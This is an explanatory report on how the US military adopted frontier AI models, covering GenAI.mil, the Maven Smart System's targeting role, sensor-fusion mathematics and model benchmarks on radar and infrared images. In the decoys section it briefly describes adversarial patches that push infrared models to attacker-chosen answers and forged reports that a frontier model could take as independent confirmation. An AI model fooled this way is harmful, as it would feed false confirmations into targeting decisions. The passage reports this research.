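# Military uses of frontier AI: sensor fusion, codebreaking and drone swarms, and the case for alliances of democracies

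## Frontier models and how they reached the armed forces

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can summarise a report, write software, translate a radio intercept or describe a photograph. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI build these models mainly for civilian customers, and the United States has since brought them into its armed forces on a large scale. Three military uses attract particular attention. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where it is. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat encryption or digital signatures without the key. A swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another while a commander directs them as a group. Some AI executives and policy analysts argue that a lead in these capabilities could shift power between states, and they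 propose an alliance of democracies that would share powerful AI and deny it to rivals.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) uses "frontier" for the most advanced and capable large models. That definition sets no fixed cutoff, and a model that led the field a year ago may be well behind today. Under a voluntary framework that President Donald Trump set up for AI developers in 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, will test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which ones count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the agency's decisions.

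### General models and narrow ones

Armed forces used AI for decades before frontier models existed. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center paper by a Harvard study group, traces the first significant American use to the 1990s, when the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool helped planners move people and supplies. From 2017, Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to pick out objects in surveillance data, used image-recognition networks. Both are narrow systems, each able to do only the kind of task it was designed or trained for.

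To build an image classifier, engineers collect many thousands of pictures, people label each one (tank, truck, no vehicle), and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The trained network gives any new picture a score for each label. It has no label for anything else, and it performs badly on views that the training pictures lacked. Task & Purpose's *Marines must complete new course on the ‘practical application’ of AI* recounts an experiment in which Marines got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults, walking behind a tree or crouching under a cardboard box. The seeker in a simple heat-seeking missile is narrower still. It measures where in its field of view the infrared signal is strongest and steers the missile towards that point.

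Developers train a frontier model to predict the next fragment of text across a large share of everything people have published, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design that made this practical, in 2017. Because the user sets the task in ordinary words, the same model can summarise an intelligence report and then draft a supply plan without retraining. Multimodal models can also take in images, sound and, in some cases, radar returns.

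A state that cannot afford the chips, data and specialists to train its own frontier model can license one, as the Belfer Center group points out, but its government then comes to depend on the business decisions of a few technology firms. The generality of these models makes them harder to test. Engineers can run a classifier on ten thousand labelled pictures and report its error rate, but they cannot do the same for a frontier model because nobody can list all the tasks it might be given.

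### Why drones carry small models

A model's size determines where it can run. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, which a computer has to hold in memory to answer quickly. The leading companies mostly don't disclose their models' sizes, but some open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, have about a trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. The best AI chips hold a few hundred gigabytes each, so the model needs a group of them working together, and each chip draws around a kilowatt. Engineers can compress the parameters to half a byte each, at some loss of quality, but the model still takes up 500 gigabytes.

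A small quadcopter, by comparison, uses on the order of a hundred watts just to stay in the air. Computer modules suited to it draw perhaps ten to sixty watts and have 8 to 64 gigabytes of memory, and every watt they use shortens the flight. The drone can run an onboard model, a small model that runs on the drone itself and needs no link to a data centre, but it cannot run anything near the frontier.

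The drone could send its video to a data centre and wait for instructions, but an opponent can jam the radio link. Even over a good link, a large model may need several seconds for one answer, while a camera can take 30 pictures a second. In three seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres.

Models onboard a drone recognise objects, hold a course when satellite navigation fails and keep the drone clear of its neighbours. Models in data centres handle tasks that can wait a few seconds or a few hours, such as reading reports, comparing plans, writing software or looking for weaknesses in a cipher. Servers on ships, in vehicles and at command posts can run mid-sized open-weight models without a connection to a data centre. Frontier models also contribute to drones indirectly, since engineers can use them to label training pictures or write code for the small onboard models.

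### Command and control, and the targeting cycle

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. Reports travel up from sensors and units, the commander and staff decide, and orders travel down. The targeting cycle is the part of this traffic that leads to a strike. American doctrine splits it into six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, here a mobile missile launcher on a country road:

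1. Find: a satellite image or a radar return shows something that might be a launcher.
2. Fix: analysts confirm what it is and work out its position precisely enough for a weapon.
3. Track: sensors follow it as it moves, so that the position stays current.
4. Target: the staff chooses a weapon and weighs the law of war and the risk to civilians, and a commander approves the strike or refuses it.
5. Engage: a unit carries out the strike.
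6. Assess: sensors look again, and analysts judge whether the launcher still works. If it does, the cycle starts over.

Armed forces care so much about the speed of the whole loop because the launcher's crew can drive off within minutes. As data moves faster, they also have to decide where people belong in the loop. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a system with people "outside the loop" proceeds without them. Task & Purpose reported that Maj. Gen. John Jarrard, then commander of the 4th Marine Division, said at a 2026 exhibition that the Marines would not "outsource kill, no-kill decisions to an algorithm".

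Sensor fusion is used mainly in finding, fixing and tracking targets, and again in assessment, because a single sensor can seldom identify an object. Cryptanalysis can help before any camera could find the target, since a decrypted order may reveal where a launcher will be the next day. It also affects command and control as a whole, which relies on encryption to keep an opponent from reading orders and on digital signatures to keep him from forging them. Drone swarms can be used in tracking and engagement, as sensors, weapons or both. They also make command and control harder, because one person cannot steer fifty aircraft by hand. The proposed solution is an orchestrator, software that turns a commander's stated intent into tasks for many uncrewed vehicles. A frontier model is an obvious candidate for interpreting that intent.

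### Adoption in the United States

The Pentagon created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in late 2021 by merging several older bodies, and in 2025 placed it under the department's research and engineering arm (MeriTalk, *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*). The budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to include a dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems. The line was worth $13.4 billion and covered aircraft, ground vehicles, vessels and their supporting software. Only $200 million of it was specifically for AI and automation.

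Frontier models reached the armed forces through two channels, with different suppliers and security rules. On classified networks, the Pentagon had depended on a single model, Anthropic's Claude, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the department set out to replace Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate in September 2026 that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. Michael also said that users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and control and intelligence, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He was a party to the dispute and offered no measurements, so his ranking deserves little weight. He argues more convincingly for using several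 suppliers, since the leading model changes every few months and a force tied to one company falls behind when that company does.

The unclassified channel is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini for Government, which Perez describes in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform* as linked to Google Search to reduce the risk of inaccurate answers. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026. All three have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Users can chat, upload documents and have the model draw its answers from those documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

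ExecutiveGov reported that the portal had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, though it is unclear which month the figures are from. If they are right, over half of the people eligible have used it at least once. Some of that demand comes from military leadership. The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its official chatbot in January 2026, began retiring its older tool, and then ordered every Marine to take a 45-minute online AI course by the end of the year, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026). In May, the Pentagon's AI office began a 180-day pilot that places technical experts inside operational units. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes the pilot as a way to bring AI into live missions and battlefield decisions.

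### "Super intelligence" as an official word

On 13 November 2026, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The name comes from a White House executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

The executive order uses "SI" to mean whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the definition reprinted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which includes spam filters. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical future system that surpasses human abilities across the board. Mondaq's *Executive Order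 Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording and scope.

The military services followed within weeks. A Navy memo requires the new term in documents including operation orders, wargame documents and reports to Congress (Simkins, *A ‘super’ rebrand*, 2026). Marine Corps guidance adds that the rules on security, privacy, procurement and responsible use stay the same under the new name (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In a US military document from late 2026, "SI" therefore means AI. That may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a separate legal definition (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*).

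The office's work is unchanged, but the public can now see less of it. It still supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and the department's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), gives its mission as an "SI-First" military. (Trump rebranded the Defense Department as the Department of War in 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name.) Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website named only two officials in late November, where earlier versions had listed more, and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven programme.

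### What officials say the tools cannot yet do

Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, said when he announced the new name, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." Users of GenAI.mil have described it more modestly. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official said that the portal had no programming interface through which other software could call the models, that it did not work inside the e-mail inbox, and that they could not use it to build agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own.

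That last complaint is hard to reconcile with a count of 100,000 custom agents, and with a July 2026 Navy photograph of the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build them. The two sides most likely mean different things by "agent". In many product catalogues, the term covers a chat assistant with saved instructions and a few uploaded files, while the official seems to have meant software that logs into other systems and does work there. Access may also differ between users. In either case, the number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do.

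Officials mostly name clerical uses. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent's source, a person familiar with OpenAI's work, gave travel forms as an example. Military Times observed that military officials often call GenAI.mil a "force multiplier" but offer few practical examples. These accounts don't cover what frontier models do on classified networks, where the more consequential work takes place and outsiders see far less.

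Some of the limits lie in the models themselves. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant at length about military tasks. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason, which they regard as a major concern for any military use. In its answers about battlefield awareness, Copilot described itself as poorly suited to events in progress, because of delays, and better suited to long-term analysis. A model's description of its own weaknesses is weak evidence, and this one ran on GPT-4 Turbo, several generations behind the models now on GenAI.mil. The inconsistency is better evidence because the researchers observed it directly, but it also needs to be retested on current models.

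In its January 2026 rules for the GenAI.mil portal, the Marine Corps bars classified, health and personally identifiable data and warns that the portal's answers may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete (Smith, 2026, *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*). Marines must independently verify every result before putting it into an official product, and they remain accountable for how they use it.

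## How data from many sensors is combined

A radar and a camera covering the same stretch of sea have different weaknesses. The radar measures distance well, even at night and in fog, but its echo reveals little about the type of ship. The camera shows the hull and deck, but it gives only a rough distance and is useless in fog. Sensor fusion combines their data so that each makes up for the other's gaps, and it also estimates how far off the combined result may be. The core mathematics has been standard since the 1960s. Neural networks have since taken over much of the recognition work, and multimodal frontier models can now answer questions about the images.

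### One clock, one map, one object

Each sensor records time by its own clock and position relative to itself, so fusion software first converts all readings to a common time and map. If two clocks differ by three seconds, a ship moving at 10 metres per second appears in two places 30 metres apart. A drone camera whose pointing direction is off by one degree misplaces an object 5 kilometres away by almost 90 metres. Engineers measure these offsets by aiming the sensors at landmarks at known positions.

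The software then decides which readings belong to the same object, a step called data association. It predicts where each ship already on the map should be by now and measures how far each new reading is from that prediction. The distance is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely errors are spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the truth. A reading more than about three standard deviations from the prediction probably belongs to another ship. In a crowded harbour, several pairings of readings and ships may fit, and more complex systems keep all of them until later readings rule some out. A wrong match causes lasting errors, because every later step then averages measurements of two different ships.

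When position alone can't show whether two sensors have detected the same object, the object's appearance can, but general models are not yet good at this kind of matching. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) used 500 cases in which a vehicle left the view of a car's front camera and later appeared in the rear one, and tested whether people and models could pick it out from at least three candidates. People chose correctly 94.0 per cent of the time. Seven general vision-language models did not consistently beat ordinary image-retrieval software, which compares pictures for visual similarity.

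### Weighting the readings

Suppose the radar puts a ship at 1,000 metres with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the camera puts it at 1,060 metres with a standard deviation of 60. If neither sensor has a systematic bias and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each reading a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance (the square of the standard deviation, σ):

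w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The variance of the fused estimate is:

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The camera's standard deviation is twice the radar's, so its variance is four times as large. The weights are therefore 0.8 for the radar and 0.2 for the camera. The fused distance is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,060 = 1,012 metres, with a standard deviation of about 27 metres, slightly below the radar's 30.

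The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, extends the same weighting over time to track a moving ship, alternating between two steps. The prediction step moves the old estimate forward using the ship's speed and increases the uncertainty, since the ship may have turned or slowed. The update step averages the prediction with the next reading, again weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

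If the ship is moving away at 5 metres per second, its predicted distance ten seconds later is 1,062 metres. The standard deviation rises from 27 to about 33 metres to allow for manoeuvres. The radar now reads 1,090 metres. The prediction and the reading are almost equally uncertain, so the new estimate lies near the middle, at about 1,078 metres, with a standard deviation of 22. The filter doesn't need to store old readings, because the current estimate and its uncertainty summarise them. It therefore needs little enough computing power to run many times a second on a very small processor.

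Identification uses probabilities instead of distances. Suppose one ship in ten is a warship, and image software correctly flags 80 per cent of warships but also flags 10 per cent of merchant ships. Out of 100 ships, it will flag 8 warships and 9 merchant ships, so a flagged ship has only a 47 per cent chance of being a warship. If a radio receiver with the same error rates also flags it, the probability rises to 88 per cent. As with the distances, this calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently.

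### When sensors share an error

The weakest assumption in combining sensor data is often that the sources are independent. Haze may degrade two cameras at once, and two sensors may rely on the same faulty map. One report can also reach a headquarters by two routes and look like two confirmations.

With a correlation ρ between the errors, the variance of the weighted average gains a third term:

σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

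If the radar and camera errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined variance is 576 + 144 + 288 = 1,008, which is a standard deviation of about 32 metres. The fused estimate is then less accurate than the radar alone, but the system still reports 27 metres because it uses the formula for independent errors. At this correlation, the best weight for the camera is zero.

Engineers who know the correlation can include it in the calculation. When they don't know it, a method called covariance intersection produces an uncertainty that holds for any correlation. In the ship example, the uncertainty stays at the radar's 30 metres. This protects against false confidence, but it gives up real improvement when the errors are independent.

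### Fusion by neural networks

The formulas need numbers such as distances and bearings, and a photograph doesn't come as a distance. Neural networks can learn from examples how to combine images, and engineers have to choose the stage at which the data meet:

- Early fusion feeds the raw data from all sensors into one network. It keeps the most detail but needs images that line up almost pixel for pixel.
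- Feature fusion gives each sensor its own network, which reduces the input to a list of numbers describing edges, shapes or textures. Another network then combines the lists.
- Late fusion lets each network reach its own decision ("ship, 80 per cent") and combines the decisions. One sensor can drop out without stopping the others, but faint evidence that no single network picked up is lost.

Much of the published work pairs ordinary satellite photographs with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected as a satellite or aircraft moves. This radar works through cloud and darkness. *TerraScope* (2026) compared a model that used only photographs with versions that also used radar, and every form of fusion improved results substantially. But more data doesn't always help. According to *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (2026),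 even two clear images can cause errors in a joint detector if they don't correspond closely enough.

Another approach maps different kinds of data into one shared representation. Each kind of data has its own network, called an encoder, that converts an input into a long list of numbers. Training moves the lists for matching inputs closer together and the others farther apart, until a radar image of an airfield, a photograph of it and the words "airfield with two runways" end up close together. Text is often used to link the other kinds of data. *Beyond Omni* (2026), for instance, aligns thermal images with ordinary ones through paired captions. According to the survey *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2026), connecting such encoders to a large language model is now a common way to build models for satellite imagery.

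A shortage of training examples limits all of these methods. Captioned photographs are plentiful online, but radar images are expensive and often restricted, and only specialists can label them, as *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) explains. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) describes a similar shortage in infrared, where the few images with descriptions also resemble one another.

### What a multimodal frontier model adds

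A conventional fusion system answers the questions its designers planned for. With a multimodal frontier model, an analyst can ask in plain language which piers have a ship that was not there on Tuesday, or whether any image from the past week fits a written report of a convoy. Given a new sensor's manual and a few sample files, the model can also explain the file format and write software to convert the data. Some of these abilities are recent. When Johansson and Riihonen questioned Copilot, it answered that audio recordings had to be converted to text before a language model could use them, a step that multimodal models can skip.

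Some evidence suggests that general models can link data from different sensors. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a photograph from above and several radar images, and asked which radar image, if any, showed the same place. GPT-4o scored highest, with 73.2 per cent correct. Most models built for satellite images scored between 20 and 30 per cent. The general models tested are now several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

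The same test showed that the models were weak at geometry. No model chose the right length, distance or area from a list more than 37 per cent of the time, although the wrong options were all at least 30 per cent off. A tracking system that works to within tens of metres cannot use measurements this inaccurate.

Speed is another obstacle. A Kalman filter updates in a tiny fraction of a second, far faster than a large model can answer. That alone makes a frontier model better suited to interpreting tracks than to producing them.

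Fusion also needs calibrated confidence, meaning that about 80 per cent of answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right. The weighting formula gives a sensor too much weight if its stated error is 30 metres but its actual error is usually 100. If a model describes an object as "probably" a launcher, it provides no standard deviation for the formula, and infrared tests give reason to doubt the wording as well.

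### Scores on radar and infrared images

*XLSAR-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, is the most demanding recent test on radar. It uses 405 complete radar scenes, averaging 7,153 pixels on each side, while earlier tests mostly used patches of 256 to 800 pixels. It includes 14,250 multiple-choice questions and further tasks on locating objects and describing scenes. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-flash answered 67.5 per cent of the English questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol answered 63.3 per cent correctly. Human experts scored between 70 and 100 per cent, depending on the task.

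Those averages flatter the models. Almost half of the questions ask only for the type of an object that the question already points to, which is what the models do best:

| Task (English, per cent) | GLM-5.3-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of a specified object | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| Judge where objects lie relative to each other | 59.5 | 47.7 |
| Count objects in a marked region | 54.7 | 50.9 |
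| Count objects in the whole scene | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Identify all land uses in the whole scene | 15.6 | 25.9 |
| Locate a described object (average overlap) | 0.7 | 11.0 |

The last row measures overlap, which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect box scores 100. GPT-6.1-sol did far better than the other models, but if half overlap counts as success, it still failed on roughly nine objects in ten. Image size is a likely cause. If software shrinks a 7,000-pixel scene to 1,000 pixels, a ship 20 pixels long shrinks to about three. The written descriptions also had errors. For one scene with 467 ships spread over nine stretches of coast, GLM-5.3-flash left out how the ships were distributed, and for another it described airport facilities for which the image gave no evidence.

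Training on radar images fixed only part of this. The researchers adapted an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, small enough for a well-equipped drone, and its score on the questions rose from 33.7 to 74.7 per cent, above both large models. But its ability to locate objects stayed near zero. Software that passes precise work to ordinary programs looks more promising. *GeoScope* (2026) does this without retraining, and it raised one model's accuracy by 20.3 points on one task with images from outside the main dataset. That test had only 59 questions, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 36 points.

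The evidence on whether specialised models beat general ones is mixed. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the specialised models mostly lost, and many scored about as well without the image, which means they were guessing from the wording. *VLRS-Bench* (2026) found that specialised models often outperform larger general ones at reasoning about satellite images. *Earth-OneVision* (2026), with just 2 billion parameters, reached 80.7 per cent on a different set of radar questions. Performance seems to depend heavily on the underlying language model. On the large radar scenes, the older specialist GeoChat scored 26 per cent, about what guessing would give, while the newer SARChat reached 61 per cent.

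The best general models do well on infrared images, measured by correct answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the 680 questions in *IF-Bench* (2025), which cover 499 infrared images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.2 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 82.8 per cent. It also checked whether the models' explanations cited heat, as they should for an infrared image. Across all the models, 36.9 per cent of the correct answers came with an explanation that failed this check, often because it relied on colour or texture. For the strongest models, the share was roughly 4 to 18 per cent.

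The researchers then replaced the infrared images with artificial daylight versions made from them. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.6 to 70.0 per cent, which is unsurprising because the shapes were still visible. But the models expressed hardly any more uncertainty, even though they no longer had direct evidence of heat. The scoring is also questionable because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were judges as well as models under test, and Huang and colleagues checked their verdicts against human ones on only 48 items.

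Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, tested whether models can read actual temperatures from images, using about 55,000 questions and 25 models. Gemini 3 Pro was right 74 per cent of the time when comparing the temperatures of two people, against 84 per cent for humans. When reading the temperature of a marked point, Gemini 3 Pro had an average error of 1.9°C, against 2.7°C for humans. Two smaller models sometimes ignored the image and answered 37°C, normal body temperature.

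### Missing data and unfamiliar conditions

If the radar stops sending data, a Kalman filter skips the update and its uncertainty estimate grows until the next reading. A neural network has no such built-in response. If every training example included both radar and camera data, an empty radar input can make the network's whole output unreliable, so engineers often hide one sensor's data at random during training. *TerraScope* learns to rely on photographs where the sky is clear and on radar under cloud.

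Conditions that differ from the training data are harder to deal with, because nothing in the input marks the change. Many test scores don't reveal the problem either. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs radar images of armoured vehicles with captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". The training images were taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15, and each type of vehicle is represented by a single serial number. A high score on such a test would show that a model recognises the same tank from almost the same angle, but would be little evidence that it could recognise another T-72 under camouflage netting.

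*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former naval officer, reports that image-recognition models failed on sonar pictures because the sensor data were poor. Vasankari concludes that data, more than algorithms, is the main limit on military AI. The radar and infrared scores above support this conclusion, since a small model gained more from training on a modest number of suitable images than the large models gained from their size.

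### Decoys and false signals

An opponent can also deliberately corrupt the data. When British bombers attacked Hamburg in July 1943, they dropped bundles of metal-coated strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Jamming overwhelms a sensor with noise, while spoofing gives it a believable false signal. In the simplest form of spoofing, a ship's crew broadcasts a false position on the automatic identification system that large ships carry.

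Fusion makes some deceptions harder. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, but it has no warm engine, and its radar echo is weak unless someone adds metal. A decoy has to imitate three physical properties at once to fool a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar. Three cameras offer much less protection, since the same appearance may fool all of them.

The basic formula offers no protection against a false signal. Suppose one moves the camera's reading from 1,060 to 1,500 metres. The fused estimate rises to 1,100 metres, but the reported standard deviation stays at 27 metres because the variance formula doesn't use the readings. A check during data association would catch this case because the two readings are 500 metres apart, more than seven times the 67 metres that their combined errors would normally explain. With only two sensors, however, the software can detect that something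 is wrong but not which reading to discard.

Deception is more dangerous when it affects something the sensors share. Many of them get their time and position from satellite navigation, so one false signal can shift all their readings together, and the readings will still agree. Independent references, such as known landmarks or motion sensors that need no outside signal, can expose the shift.

Neural networks add their own weaknesses. *InfraPatch* (2026) studies small grey patches that push models adapted to infrared images towards a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. A frontier model that reads reports alongside images may also read forged ones, and a forged report that matches a decoy looks like independent confirmation. In the earlier identification example, a decoy that matches a warship on both the camera and the radio receiver would be given an 88 per cent probability of being one.

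## Sensor fusion in targeting systems

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven, uses sensor fusion on a large scale. American forces have used it to help Ukraine find Russian equipment and, in 2026, to pick targets in a war with Iran. Officials and journalists credit it with enormous gains in speed, but most of their figures come from exercises, conference remarks or a single unnamed official. There is much less public information about how often the system is wrong.

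### From drone video to a shared map

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, 2026). The project's first head, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, won approval by demonstrating a neural network that a start-up had trained for $120,000 to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

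The first results in the field were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, during a raid, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 per cent accuracy in the Middle East a week into combat trials. The two figures may not conflict, because an accuracy rate can include objects that a network correctly ignores, while the Somali figure counts only its alerts.

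From 2018, Cukor worked with Palantir and others on a single map that would show Maven's detections alongside other data. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In an early trial, the software searched satellite images and flagged a decommissioned tank for soldiers to confirm. After they did, the software sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024).

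### What the software proposes and what people decide

By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version of the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The system can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts used to consult these sources on separate systems, and some came as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

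Typically, image-recognition networks search satellite or drone pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst confirms or rejects each one. The software then lists the aircraft or artillery that could hit the target and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person chooses one, and the request goes up the chain of command. After the strike, analysts use the same screen to judge the damage.

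The software proposes both the target and the weapon, and people accept or refuse each proposal. They also have to decide whether the target is lawful. The map can show sites that forces must not strike, but only if someone has entered them and kept the entries up to date.

### What the language model adds

Analysts using Maven can question a language model in ordinary words, and it searches both reports and detections for the answer. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Forty detections of lorries over two weeks, together with an intercepted message, may reveal a supply route that a single detection would not. Batir said the models also help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and draft possible courses of action. CSIS describes using them to search the rules on which intelligence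 the United States may release to allies.

It is unclear how much Claude, the model in Maven until the Pentagon began replacing it, contributed to choosing targets. Two unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance (Anews, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). Manson says that the language models do not find targets in images but speed up the surrounding steps. Both accounts would be true if image networks and existing intelligence supplied the locations and Claude helped to sort them. That division would make sense because general models measure distances badly. The ranking would still matter a great deal, since it influences what a commander looks at first.

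### Where the speed claims come from

The most repeated claim about staffing is that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco based it on a visit to one exercise and interviews with people who built or used the corps's targeting system. Readers cannot check what "performance" covers because she considered the system's details unsuitable for publication, and an exercise against practice targets is easier than a war.

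Retellings have added to the claim. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says 20 soldiers complete tasks that once required 2,000. Money.bg's Bulgarian article *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* says the software reduces weeks of work by 2,000 analysts to a few hours for 20 people, but Probasco's comparison does not include those lengths of time.

Republic World writes that targeting information which once took 12 hours now takes under a minute. The 12-hour figure matches the 743 minutes that the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly needed in its 2020 exercise. The one-minute figure comes from an August 2024 conference talk by the Corps's General John Cogbill, who said, according to C4ISRNET, that the unit could complete a "target pass" in that time. MeriTalk (2024) quoted him as saying that the exercise used AI to identify possible targets and then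 passed them digitally to a shooter. It is unclear whether the minute includes the image search and legal review or only the transmission. No published trial with timings appears to support the figure.

Army leaders have a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, according to Probasco, though the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* makes it sound close. If 20 people split the work and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In 2024, one senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which would cut the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

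GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold increase to one anonymous official in Manson's book. The official may be right, but there is no published measurement.

Figures comparing accuracy with that of human analysts are just as scarce. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent and fell sharply in snow. Developers have updated the networks many times since, so these figures are for an old version.

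### Ukraine, NATO and Iran

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Corps helped to set up a targeting cell in Europe. Manson recounts that the software performed badly with snow and tanks, and that companies retrained it overnight on new satellite images, including those of the Russian column outside Kyiv. By May, the Americans were regularly passing locations to Ukraine, which they called "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". According to Kraus, they passed 70 on some days, and the record was 267.

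NATO completed the purchase of its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. It was the main platform in the exercise Steadfast Duel that October. The software can restrict what each user sees according to role and clearance, which suits an alliance. Probasco says this helped NATO members take part in an American exercise in 2023. NATO has publicly described using its version only in exercises, which give little indication of how it would perform in a war.

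The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson's reporting confirms that American forces used Maven, but she cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners had worked on the target list before the war began, so the number partly reflects their preparation.

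*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Both rates are far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can supposedly process, or even the 1,000 it could process without language models. Something other than Maven's processing capacity probably limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time needed for approval.

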